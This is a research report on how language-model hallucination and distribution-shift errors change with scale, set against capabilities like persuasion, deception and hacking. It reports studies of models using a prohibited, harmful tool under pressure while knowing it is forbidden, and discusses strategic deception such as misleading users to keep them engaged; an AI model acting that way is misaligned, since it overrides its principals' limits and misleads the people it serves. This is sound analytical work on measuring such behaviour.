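# How Unintended Errors and Strategic Capabilities of Language Models Change with Scale

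## What is being compared, and what "scale" means

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers have made these models steadily larger, and researchers have studied how the models' behaviour changes as they grow. Some of this research concerns failures, such as the invented court cases that lawyers have submitted to judges after consulting a chatbot. Other research concerns abilities an adversary could use, such as persuading people, deceiving them and breaking into computers.

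This report tests one reading of the records, which is that errors fade with scale while strategic abilities keep growing, so that deliberate harm comes to outweigh accidental harm. The first two parts of this claim describe measured trends, and the third is an inference about their consequences. Any of the three could be wrong even if the others hold, so the later sections test them separately, starting with the trends.

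Few people defend exactly that claim, but some make similar ones. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out a plan from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for avoiding harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole. They leave AI mistakes out of the plan because they judge severe harm from mistakes "significantly less likely" than severe harm from misuse, or from a system that knowingly acts against its developer's intent. They list better AI capabilities as one remedy for mistakes. Their main argument, however, is that ordinary engineering practice such as testing should work about as well for AI mistakes as it does for human ones, because no adversary is working against the safeguards. That argument does not depend on how mistakes change with scale.

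In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) expect the harm from hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) to rise in proportion to how much people use the models. They suggest that harm from strategic deception could rise more than in proportion to capability. The first claim is about usage and the second is about capability, and neither is the same as model size.

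### Training and post-training

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, they feed a very large amount of text to a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The text is split into short pieces called tokens. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This lowers the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which here is 4, meaning that the model does as well as if it were picking at random among four equally likely tokens.

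The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Its habits as an assistant, such as answering questions, refusing requests or admitting ignorance, come largely from post-training. Developers train the base model further on sample answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which they reward some outputs and penalise others. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, says this stage teaches models, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and be honest assistants.

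Post-training therefore affects both halves of the claim. Without any change in a model's size, rewarding agreement with the user can make it repeat the user's false beliefs, and rewarding it for admitting ignorance can make it invent less. Evaluators then choose the prompts, tools, extra training and computing time for testing the finished model, which they call elicitation. A model that fails a task in a bare chat window may complete it with a code editor and more time.

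### The shapes of a trend

A scaling trend is a regular relation between a measure of a model's behaviour and a measure of its size. Researchers often describe these trends as power laws or as logarithmic, and progress over time as exponential, and these terms are easy to confuse.

- In a **power law**, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the result by a fixed factor. For a falling quantity, *y* = *a*·*x*^(−*b*).
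- In a **logarithmic trend**, multiplying the input by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount: *y* = *p* + *q*·log₁₀ *x*.
- In **exponential growth over time**, the quantity multiplies by a fixed factor in every equal period: *y* = *y*₀·2^(*t*/*d*), where *d* is the doubling time.

Some invented numbers show the difference:

| Trend | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law: error rate, each step ten times the compute | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
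| Logarithmic: test score, each step ten times the compute | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| Exponential: length of task completed, each step six months | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |

The same results can follow a different curve when plotted against time instead of training compute. If developers multiply training compute by ten every two years, the error rate in the table halves every two years, which is an exponential decline over time. Under the same assumption, the test score gains five points every two years, which is a straight line. The vertical axis matters too, because a percentage can't go below 0 or above 100, while task length has no upper limit. "How far the curves can be compared" discusses this obstacle and others.

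### Four horizontal axes

The simplest measure of size is the number of parameters. It works well for comparing models in one family that were trained in the same way, but it ignores how much text each model was trained on. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, accounts for both. For a standard network, it is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters needs about 1.2 × 10²² operations for 200 billion tokens and ten times that for 2 trillion, so models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in how much training they received.

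Training compute also doesn't reflect better data or better methods, and it understates the ability of models trained on a stronger model's outputs. This kind of training, called distillation, passes on much of the stronger model's ability with little compute. Still, parameters and training compute are the two proper measures of scale, and the rest of this report uses "scale" to mean them.

Leading companies seldom publish either number, so many studies use the release date instead. The date combines the effects of size, data, methods, post-training and tools, which together do not advance at a constant rate. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining results and proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could share. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written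 for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, plotted those results by date. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A line fitted to dates through 2025 would have greatly underestimated the later decline, and the dates alone cannot show whether compute, data or method caused the change.

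The remaining stand-in is a general benchmark score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. It measures what a finished model can do, so it includes the effects of post-training, which pretraining loss leaves out, as Kaplan points out. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same base-model perplexity, the index still rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). This estimate suggests that about half of the progress came from something other than better text prediction. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

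Studies of error and studies of strategic capability often measure scale on different axes. A plot of hacking skill against release date includes the effects of years of improvement in post-training and tools, while a plot of hallucination against parameter count within one model family leaves most of those effects out. Comparing the two plots directly may make the risks seem to scale differently when only the axes differ.

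### Errors, capabilities and propensities

An unintended error is a failure that serves no goal of the model or its user. This category includes the trends for hallucination, for failure on unfamiliar inputs and for tasks on which larger models do worse. The section "Random and systematic error" discusses whether such errors vary between attempts or repeat consistently. A strategic capability is an ability to influence, mislead or outmanoeuvre people or systems in pursuit of a goal. The goal may belong to a criminal, a company or the model itself, in whatever sense a model has goals. The strategic capabilities with measured trends are persuasion, deception and offensive cyber skill.

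A model's capability is what it can do when someone sets it up to do its best, while its propensity is how often it does something in given conditions. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference in mathematics borrowed from educational testing. Let σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), which rises from 0 to 1. For a capability θ and a task of difficulty *b*, the chance of success is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where *a* sets how steep the rise is. This chance is one half when θ equals *b* and always rises with capability. For a propensity θ, success depends on θ staying between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. The chance of success is then proportional to σ(*a*(θ − *l*))·σ(*a*(*u* − θ)), which peaks midway between the limits.

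One example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A reckless model takes the 1% chance and an overcautious one takes the certain $10, though both may be able to calculate these averages. In tests on six model families, capability and propensity together predicted success better than either did alone.

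Hallucination involves both capability and propensity. A model may lack a fact, which is a limit of capability, and it may answer anyway, which is a propensity. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues include the tendency to make claims about things one does not know among the four propensities they measure. The EU's code of practice for AI developers draws a similar line. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety chapter treats a tendency to hallucinate as a source of risk beyond a model's capabilities. Cyber offence and harmful manipulation, by contrast, are among the four risks that the code says developers must always assess.

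*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) shows how much what a model can do may differ from what it tends to do. In the experiment, models got a task and two simulated tools, each described as able to finish it. One tool was safe. The instructions prohibited the other and described the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and up to twelve messages then put increasing pressure on the model to finish, for example by citing deadlines or financial losses. The prohibited tool was quicker to use because it needed no inputs, while the safe one needed details that the model had to look up first. But models were told that both tools would reach the same result, so their choice mainly reflected their tendencies, and much less their skill. OpenAI's o3 used the prohibited tool in 10.5% of scenarios and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0%. When asked directly, models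 almost always answered that the tool was off limits.

Across the twelve models in the study, all from 2024 and 2025, the correlation between this behaviour and a general score based on users' votes was only about 0.10, which is indistinguishable from no correlation in so small a group. In the one clean comparison by size, the smaller model used the prohibited tool more often. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 used it in 66.5% of scenarios, compared with 55.4% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The test is deliberately harsh, since the permitted route never works, and its percentages do not estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use. But they show that growing capability is poor evidence of growing propensity. Harm that a model causes on its own initiative requires both capability and propensity, while a criminal who misuses a model mainly needs its capability and a way past its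 safeguards.

### Accident, misuse and structure

The contrast between deliberate and accidental harm comes from an older way of sorting AI risks. By 2019, analysts commonly divided these risks into misuse, in which people use AI unethically or maliciously, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division leaves out structural risk, which is harm that arises because a technology changes the incentives around it or because existing incentives push people to use it unsafely.

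They illustrate the point with the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They did so because they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive and feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system, but a more accurate one would not have saved the victim. Fewer model errors may therefore not lead to fewer accidents if the people deploying the model respond by removing safeguards.

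The 2019 division has no separate category for a system that deceives people without being asked to. Such deception would count as an accident because it is unintended, yet it has more in common with an attack. Shah and colleagues therefore split the accident category into mistakes and misalignment. A mistake is harm the system did not know it would cause, as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line without knowing it needs maintenance. Misalignment is harm the system causes knowingly, against its developer's intent. "Deliberate harm" in the claim under test covers both misuse and misalignment, which need different evidence.

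### One false sentence, several causes

Mistakes are harder to distinguish from deception than one would expect from their definitions. Shi and colleagues place misleading outputs on a spectrum from behavioural deception, which is a side effect of training, to strategic deception, in which a system selects the misleading output because it advances an objective. They call any output deceptive if it systematically creates or maintains false beliefs, so hallucination counts as behavioural deception. They also classify misleading outputs by what is misrepresented and by whether the method is fabrication, omission, or framing that is literally true but misleading.

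Shi and colleagues' central example is a model that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have information to the contrary but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or the user's false belief may serve an objective the model has, such as keeping the user engaged. The sentence is identical in all three cases. Shi and colleagues label it strategic only if there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents the false belief as useful to that objective, and selected the output on that basis.

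They also argue that training data limits behavioural deception, while only a model's capabilities limit strategic deception. This is a narrower version of the claim this report examines, and they support it with reasoning rather than a fitted curve. Most existing tests could not settle it. Of the 50 benchmarks they surveyed, all test for fabrication, 18% test for omission, and 58% address behavioural deception. A typical hallucination test counts the answers that contradict known facts, so it would count a strategic lie as another error.

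Evaluators can try to separate the causes by varying the incentive. They can ask the same model the question about the supplement under neutral instructions and under instructions that reward sales. If the false answer is more common under the sales instructions, that supports an explanation in terms of goals, though a learned habit of going along with instructions could produce the same shift. Evaluators therefore also examine the model's written reasoning and internal activity where they can.

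## Hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for. Each invented a different answer, and one described an investment fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange. None admitted ignorance or asked for context. Larger models tend to have more of the right answers, but the evidence is much more mixed on whether they are more likely to acknowledge when they lack one.

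This section covers plain questions, where nothing in the task rewards a false answer over a true one. The "Persuasion" section covers the accuracy of claims that models make while trying to persuade, and "Deception in evaluations" covers falsehoods that a model appears to recognise as false.

### Why models make up facts

Some hallucinations repeat errors in the training text, such as the popular misconceptions behind the TruthfulQA benchmark ("Tasks on which larger models do worse"). But Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would sometimes produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text were true. Their proof turns writing into a sorting problem. Take a large set of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half plausible false ones picked at random. Let *V* be the number of valid statements that exist and *E* the number of plausible false ones.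 Now label a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*. The share of falsehoods in the model's own writing is then at least

2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − *V*/*E* − δ

Here δ is the difference between how often the training text falls above the threshold and how often the model's output does. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

The factor of 2 arises because the model writes each false statement above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/*E*, while that statement makes up only 1/(2*E*) of the sorting set. True statements below the threshold also matter. If δ is small, the model puts about as much total probability below the threshold as the training text does. Few true statements are there, so most of that probability goes to false ones.

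A language model can learn to tell correct spellings from wrong ones because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern distinguishes a person's birthday from the 364 wrong dates. For facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items appear only once in a sample, there are probably many more that don't appear at all. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, and these appear many times in the training text.

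Neither bound includes the number of parameters. A bigger network can't work out a birthday that its training text never mentioned. More text helps when it repeats facts, but it also brings in new facts that appear only once. Size could help more when the text contained a fact often enough but the network failed to store it. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this kind of failure may explain invented references to books and articles, since most publications appear in many places online.

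The bounds apply to base models. A finished model can avoid the errors by outputting "I don't know", so hallucination is not inevitable in the systems people use.

### Why models guess

Post-training teaches models to say "I don't know" to some extent, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing instead. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0, so a model scores higher on average by guessing, however unsure it is.

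Now suppose a wrong answer loses *L* points. The expected score from answering with confidence *p* is *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). An examiner who wants models to answer only above confidence *t* should therefore set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model with 60% confidence should then abstain, because its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. A model with 80% confidence should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2.

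Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. They also tested two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first without mentioning a scoring rule and then after telling the models that errors carried no penalty.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
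| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no penalty for errors | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, no penalty for errors | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

In the first pair of runs, o4-mini had higher accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. In the second pair, GPT-5-mini had slightly higher accuracy. The instruction alone raised GPT-5-mini's wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7% of all questions. A hallucination rate can therefore more than triple without any change in the model's size, training or knowledge.

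Kalai and colleagues then tried a simple remedy on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice, compared its answers and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced wrong answers for every model, but it also cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer focused on accuracy would have dropped the remedy. When the question included the grading rules for errors and abstentions, a version of the remedy improved every model's score.

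The experiment shows that scoring models by accuracy penalizes caution. It is weaker evidence that this scoring is the main reason models hallucinate, since developers can train for other goals, and GPT-5-mini abstained on most SimpleQA questions without special instruction. Incentives are also only part of the problem, because even when the question stated stakes equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points for an error, all four large models were so overconfident that they scored below zero, worse than a model that never answers would score.

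Declining to answer when unsure doesn't necessarily require a large model. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know", while a model that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

### Knowing more and admitting ignorance

A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without its denominator, because knowledge and caution can move in opposite directions. Suppose model A answers 40% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, while model B answers 70% correctly and guesses wrongly on 80% of the rest. Model B gives wrong answers to a smaller share of all questions (24% versus 30%), but to a larger share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly (80% versus 50%).

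| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40% | 70% |
| No answer | 30% | 6% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 30% | 24% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 80% |
| Wrong, out of answers given | 43% | 26% |

B hallucinates less than A by two of the three measures, but much more by the third. B is better for typical questions, but A is better for questions that neither model can answer correctly, because it responds "I don't know" to half of them.

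The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is the share it can't answer multiplied by how often it guesses on those. Wrong answers become rarer with scale only if the share it can't answer shrinks by a larger factor than the guessing rate grows. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that larger models at the time avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. In the example above, if A had guessed on only 20% of the questions it couldn't answer, it would have been wrong on 12% of all questions. B would then have been wrong twice as often as A, even though B knows far more.

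### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that measures knowledge and guessing separately. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, built the test. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, and each has a short exact answer, such as a date or a number. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. Models get no search tool and are instructed to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

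A second model then grades each answer as correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or not attempted (*a*). From these counts come three numbers:

- accuracy = *c*/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)
- hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*), which leaves the correct answers out of the denominator
- Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The index uses the scoring rule from the last section with a penalty of 1, so guessing raises a model's expected score when its answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. A model that never answers scores 0, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 models in November 2025 because only three scored above 0.

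The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article about the results, instead defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers. But the article gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which add up to more than 100% and so can't be shares of the same total. The model gave wrong answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it did not get right, or about 40% of all questions. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that the model scored 13 on the benchmark's index, far ahead of every earlier model, mainly because it knew more.

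Interpreting a hallucination rate requires knowing the model's accuracy. In a 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort had the highest accuracy, 67%, and an index of 43. The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model was wrong on about 24% of all questions, or about 73% of those it did not get right.

The same subtraction works for Claude 4.1 Opus, which had the best index (4.8) in the 2025 paper. For the other models in the table, the last column is the rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not get right.

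| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (of questions not answered correctly) | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 54% | 88% | 40% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | about 49% | about 31% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 67% | about 73% | about 24% |

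The last two rows resemble the invented models A and B. Fable 5.1 has far more knowledge than Claude 4.1 Opus and gives fewer wrong answers overall, but it is more likely to guess when it lacks the answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku has much less knowledge than Fable 5.1 but gives about as many wrong answers, because it guesses much less often.

The highest accuracy on the test has risen over time, while OpenAI's hallucination rates rose and then fell. The highest accuracy went from 39% in the November 2025 paper to 54% with Gemini 3 Pro and 67% with Claude Fable 5.1. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's hallucination rates went from 81% for GPT-5 to 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then down to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that this last drop came without a loss of accuracy. My best guess is that a change in post-training caused it, but I can't tell from the release dates whether the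 cause was instead a change in model size.

A low hallucination rate also doesn't show that a model is knowledgeable. In the Artificial Analysis ranking that put Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, 1%. When it can't answer a question correctly, it almost never gives a wrong answer.

These percentages don't estimate how often models are wrong in everyday use, because Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer and checked their difficulty against leading models of 2025. Many products also let the model search the web. All these comparisons plot models by release date, so they provide little evidence about the effect of scale itself.

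### Impossible requests and invented names

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) looks more directly at scale, in models whose sizes are public. The study gave 270 newly written, impossible programming requests to 17 open-weight models with 6.7 billion to 671 billion parameters. Some requests broke a mathematical theorem or contradicted themselves, and others asked for a software package that sounds real but doesn't exist. The correct response was to point out the problem. Writing code that relied on the impossible or invented thing counted as a hallucination, even if the model added a warning.

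Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses using a note that explained why each request was impossible. It agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. Overall, models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. They wrongly refused only one of 1,547 similar requests that did have a solution, so they weren't refusing at random.

| Model size | Theoretical impossibilities | Plausible invented names | Invented JavaScript and Rust packages only |
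|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion or less | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

The correlation with size is −0.71 for theoretical impossibilities, which is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.002). For plausible names it is −0.47, which just misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (*p* = 0.059). The difference fits the argument about one-off facts. Textbooks repeat well-known impossibility results many times, so a model can learn to recognise them, while the absence of a package from a registry follows no pattern. Models caught a misspelled package name 86% of the time, but the 17 models together accepted correctly spelled fictional JavaScript packages 94% of the time.

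I would not put much weight on the size groups alone. The four smallest models date from 2023 and 2024 and the five largest from 2025 and 2026, so the large models also benefit from newer training methods. Dasu and colleagues also ran every model up to 32 billion parameters in a compressed 4-bit form and the larger ones at full precision, which may widen the gap between small and large models.

Comparisons within a family avoid some of this, but their results differ. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, with about 21 billion and 117 billion parameters, had the same overall hallucination rate of 46%. The larger did slightly better on theory (26% against 30%) and no better on plausible names (80% against 79%). Dasu and colleagues call this their cleanest comparison. However, the models use only 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion parameters for each token, so they differ much less in computation per token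 than in total size. The 7-billion and 32-billion versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, both from 2024 and both run in compressed form, had overall rates of 69% and 37%. Because these rates are overall, we can't tell how much of the improvement was on invented packages.

A large model can still hallucinate often. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study at 671 billion parameters, hallucinated on all 22 requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. In one case it supplied an install command, configuration options and a security tip for a package that has never existed. MiniMax-M3 was the exception, with a hallucination rate of 31% on plausible names. It reasons at length before answering, and on 28 of the 361 prompts it used up its output budget without answering.

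Attackers can also exploit these errors by learning which package names models tend to invent, publishing malicious code under those names, and waiting for developers to install it. The model has no goal and makes an ordinary mistake, but the attacker uses it to cause harm deliberately. Accidental and deliberate harm are therefore less clearly separate here than the claim under test implies.

When a model hallucinates about a real subject, it may not recognise the subject at all, or it may know the subject and get the details wrong. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two failures. Each question asks for an overview of about 200 words on a subject picked at random from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. The overview must include three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place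 of birth and children. A first check compares the answer with a description of the subject, and a mismatch counts as a failure to recognise the subject. If the answer passes, a second check looks for each of the three facts.

The two failures may well respond to scale differently, since a subject's name usually appears in many more texts than its minor details do. But the measurements are rough. The first check agreed with human judgment about 79% of the time and the second about 88%, and the second counts a missing fact as incorrect. Admitting ignorance earns one point out of three, so by the guessing argument a model should answer whenever it expects to score more than one point.

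### Long answers

Most of the tests so far use short answers or score each response as a whole. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined how errors change within a long answer and concluded that bigger models are less reliable. Models of several sizes wrote long factual answers, and Claude, with web search, split each answer into claims and checked them. Chakrabarti then estimated how the chance of an unsupported claim changes from the start of an answer to the end.

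Larger models were much more accurate at the start of an answer, but their error rate rose by a larger percentage as the answer went on. For the Qwen3 family on 401 general prompts, the smallest model's error rate rose by 14% over the course of an answer and the largest model's by 153%.

This measure can mislead because it is a percentage of a shrinking number. A rise from 1% to 3% is a 200% increase, while a rise from 50% to 75% is only a 50% increase, even though the second is worse. Multiplying his starting rates by the relative rises leads to a different conclusion. The last two columns below are approximate because he estimated the rates and the rises with different statistical models.

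| Qwen3 parameters | Unsupported claims at start | Relative rise | Unsupported claims at end | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | 72% | 9 |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 49% | 57% | 19 |
| 4 billion | 27% | 87% | 49% | 23 |
| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | 42% | 20 |
| 14 billion | 19% | 82% | 34% | 15 |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | 28% | 17 |

Each larger model is more accurate than the next smaller one at both the start and the end of the answer. The rise in error rate from start to end, measured in percentage points, is largest at 4 billion parameters and does not grow steadily with size. The rise is probably small for the smallest model partly because that model is already wrong most of the time and has less room to get worse.

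The same thing happens with his finding that errors "snowball". In answers that mixed true and false claims, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter model. The ratio rose because the chance of a false claim fell more after a true claim, from 74% to 29%, than after a false one, from 80% to 50%.

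I think the paper's title overstates the result, though part of its claim holds. Accuracy declines over a long answer in nearly every model tested, and scaling up to 32 billion parameters did not remove the decline. A reader who checks only the opening of a long answer from a larger model will overestimate the accuracy of the rest.

The cause of the decline is less clear. Chakrabarti proposes that once a model has written a false claim, it has to continue from it. To test this, he used a stronger model to adjust the next-token probabilities wherever the two models disagreed sharply. The adjustment kept their average disagreement fixed but reduced its spread. Across six models from three families, it removed between 35% and 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer, which is decent evidence that many of these errors are avoidable. But the adjustment uses the stronger model's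 probabilities at every step it changes, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge.

Some of the decline could also occur simply because later claims are harder, regardless of what came before them. People writing a biography tend to begin with the best-known facts and move on to obscure ones, and models that learned from such text probably do the same. The statistical model accounts for differences in difficulty between answers, but not for claims getting harder within an answer. The labels also depend on Claude's judgment, and no human checked them.

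## Failures on unfamiliar inputs

A model can also fail at a task it usually does well because the input differs from its training data. Researchers call this difference "distribution shift". A question-answering system trained on Wikipedia articles may make more mistakes with product reviews, and a model that solves a school maths problem may get the same problem wrong with different numbers.

Robustness to distribution shift can mean high accuracy on new inputs or a small gap between accuracy on familiar and new inputs. These definitions can lead to different conclusions about how scale affects robustness. In the invented example below, the shift divides every model's odds of a correct answer by three.

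| Model | Familiar inputs | New inputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| Medium | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| Large | 90% | 75% | 15 points |

The medium model gets twice as many of the new questions right as the small one, but both score 25 points lower on new questions than on familiar ones. The large model's drop is smaller only because its scores are closer to the 100% limit. The shift to new questions reduces its odds of a correct answer by the same factor as for the other two.

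### Effective robustness

Effective robustness corrects for this. Researchers test many models on both sets of inputs and fit a curve, β, that predicts accuracy on the new inputs from accuracy on the familiar ones. A model's effective robustness is then

accuracy on new inputs − β(accuracy on familiar inputs)

All three models in the table have an effective robustness of zero, because a single rule predicts all their scores. A fourth model that scored 75% on familiar inputs and 60% on new ones would have an effective robustness of 10 points, since the rule predicts a score of 50% on the new inputs.

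The measure requires a regular curve, and image classifiers often provide one. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted their accuracy on new images against their accuracy on familiar ones, stretching both axes so that the scores had no upper or lower limit. For many shifts from familiar to new images, the models fell close to a straight line. For one standard set of small photographs and a newly collected replica of it, the line explained over 99% of the variation between models. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not above it, so larger models were more accurate on new images only by about as much as their accuracy on familiar ones predicted.

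The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues also trained models to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Models that were 95% accurate on images from those hospitals were anywhere from 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% accurate on images from a new hospital. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data and irrelevant features can reverse the pattern, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar inputs do worse on new ones.

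### Natural shifts in text

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to text, testing over 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters on questions about a given passage. The familiar test, SQuAD, used Wikipedia articles, while the 15 new tests used sources such as Amazon reviews, news stories and medical papers. Almost all the models did worse on the new tests. Among models trained on SQuAD examples, those with higher SQuAD scores usually scored higher on the new tests too, by a predictable amount. Within the GPT-2 and BERT families, the number of parameters was not strongly correlated with effective robustness.

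The way a model learned the task mattered more. Models given only a prompt, with or without a few examples, did better on the new tests than models with the same SQuAD score that had been trained further. The best trained model beat the best prompted one by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two had similar scores on the new tests. For some GPT models, increasing the number of training examples from 16 to 1,024 lowered effective robustness. Scale may have helped indirectly, because small models of that period were poor at learning a task from a prompt.

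Extra training data from other question-answering tests did not reliably help either. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) found that many models trained on six such datasets were little or no more robust than models trained on SQuAD alone.

Current chatbots resemble the prompted models in these experiments because most people use them without further training. But their training data covers so much of the web that evaluators can rarely be sure which inputs are new to them. Many recent tests therefore use altered versions of well-known problems.

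### Reworded and renumbered problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school maths questions, into templates. It tested 25 models on 50 versions of each problem, with new names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions. The drop was larger for small models such as Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini and negligible for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some original questions had leaked into the training data, which would inflate the original scores. They also argued that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

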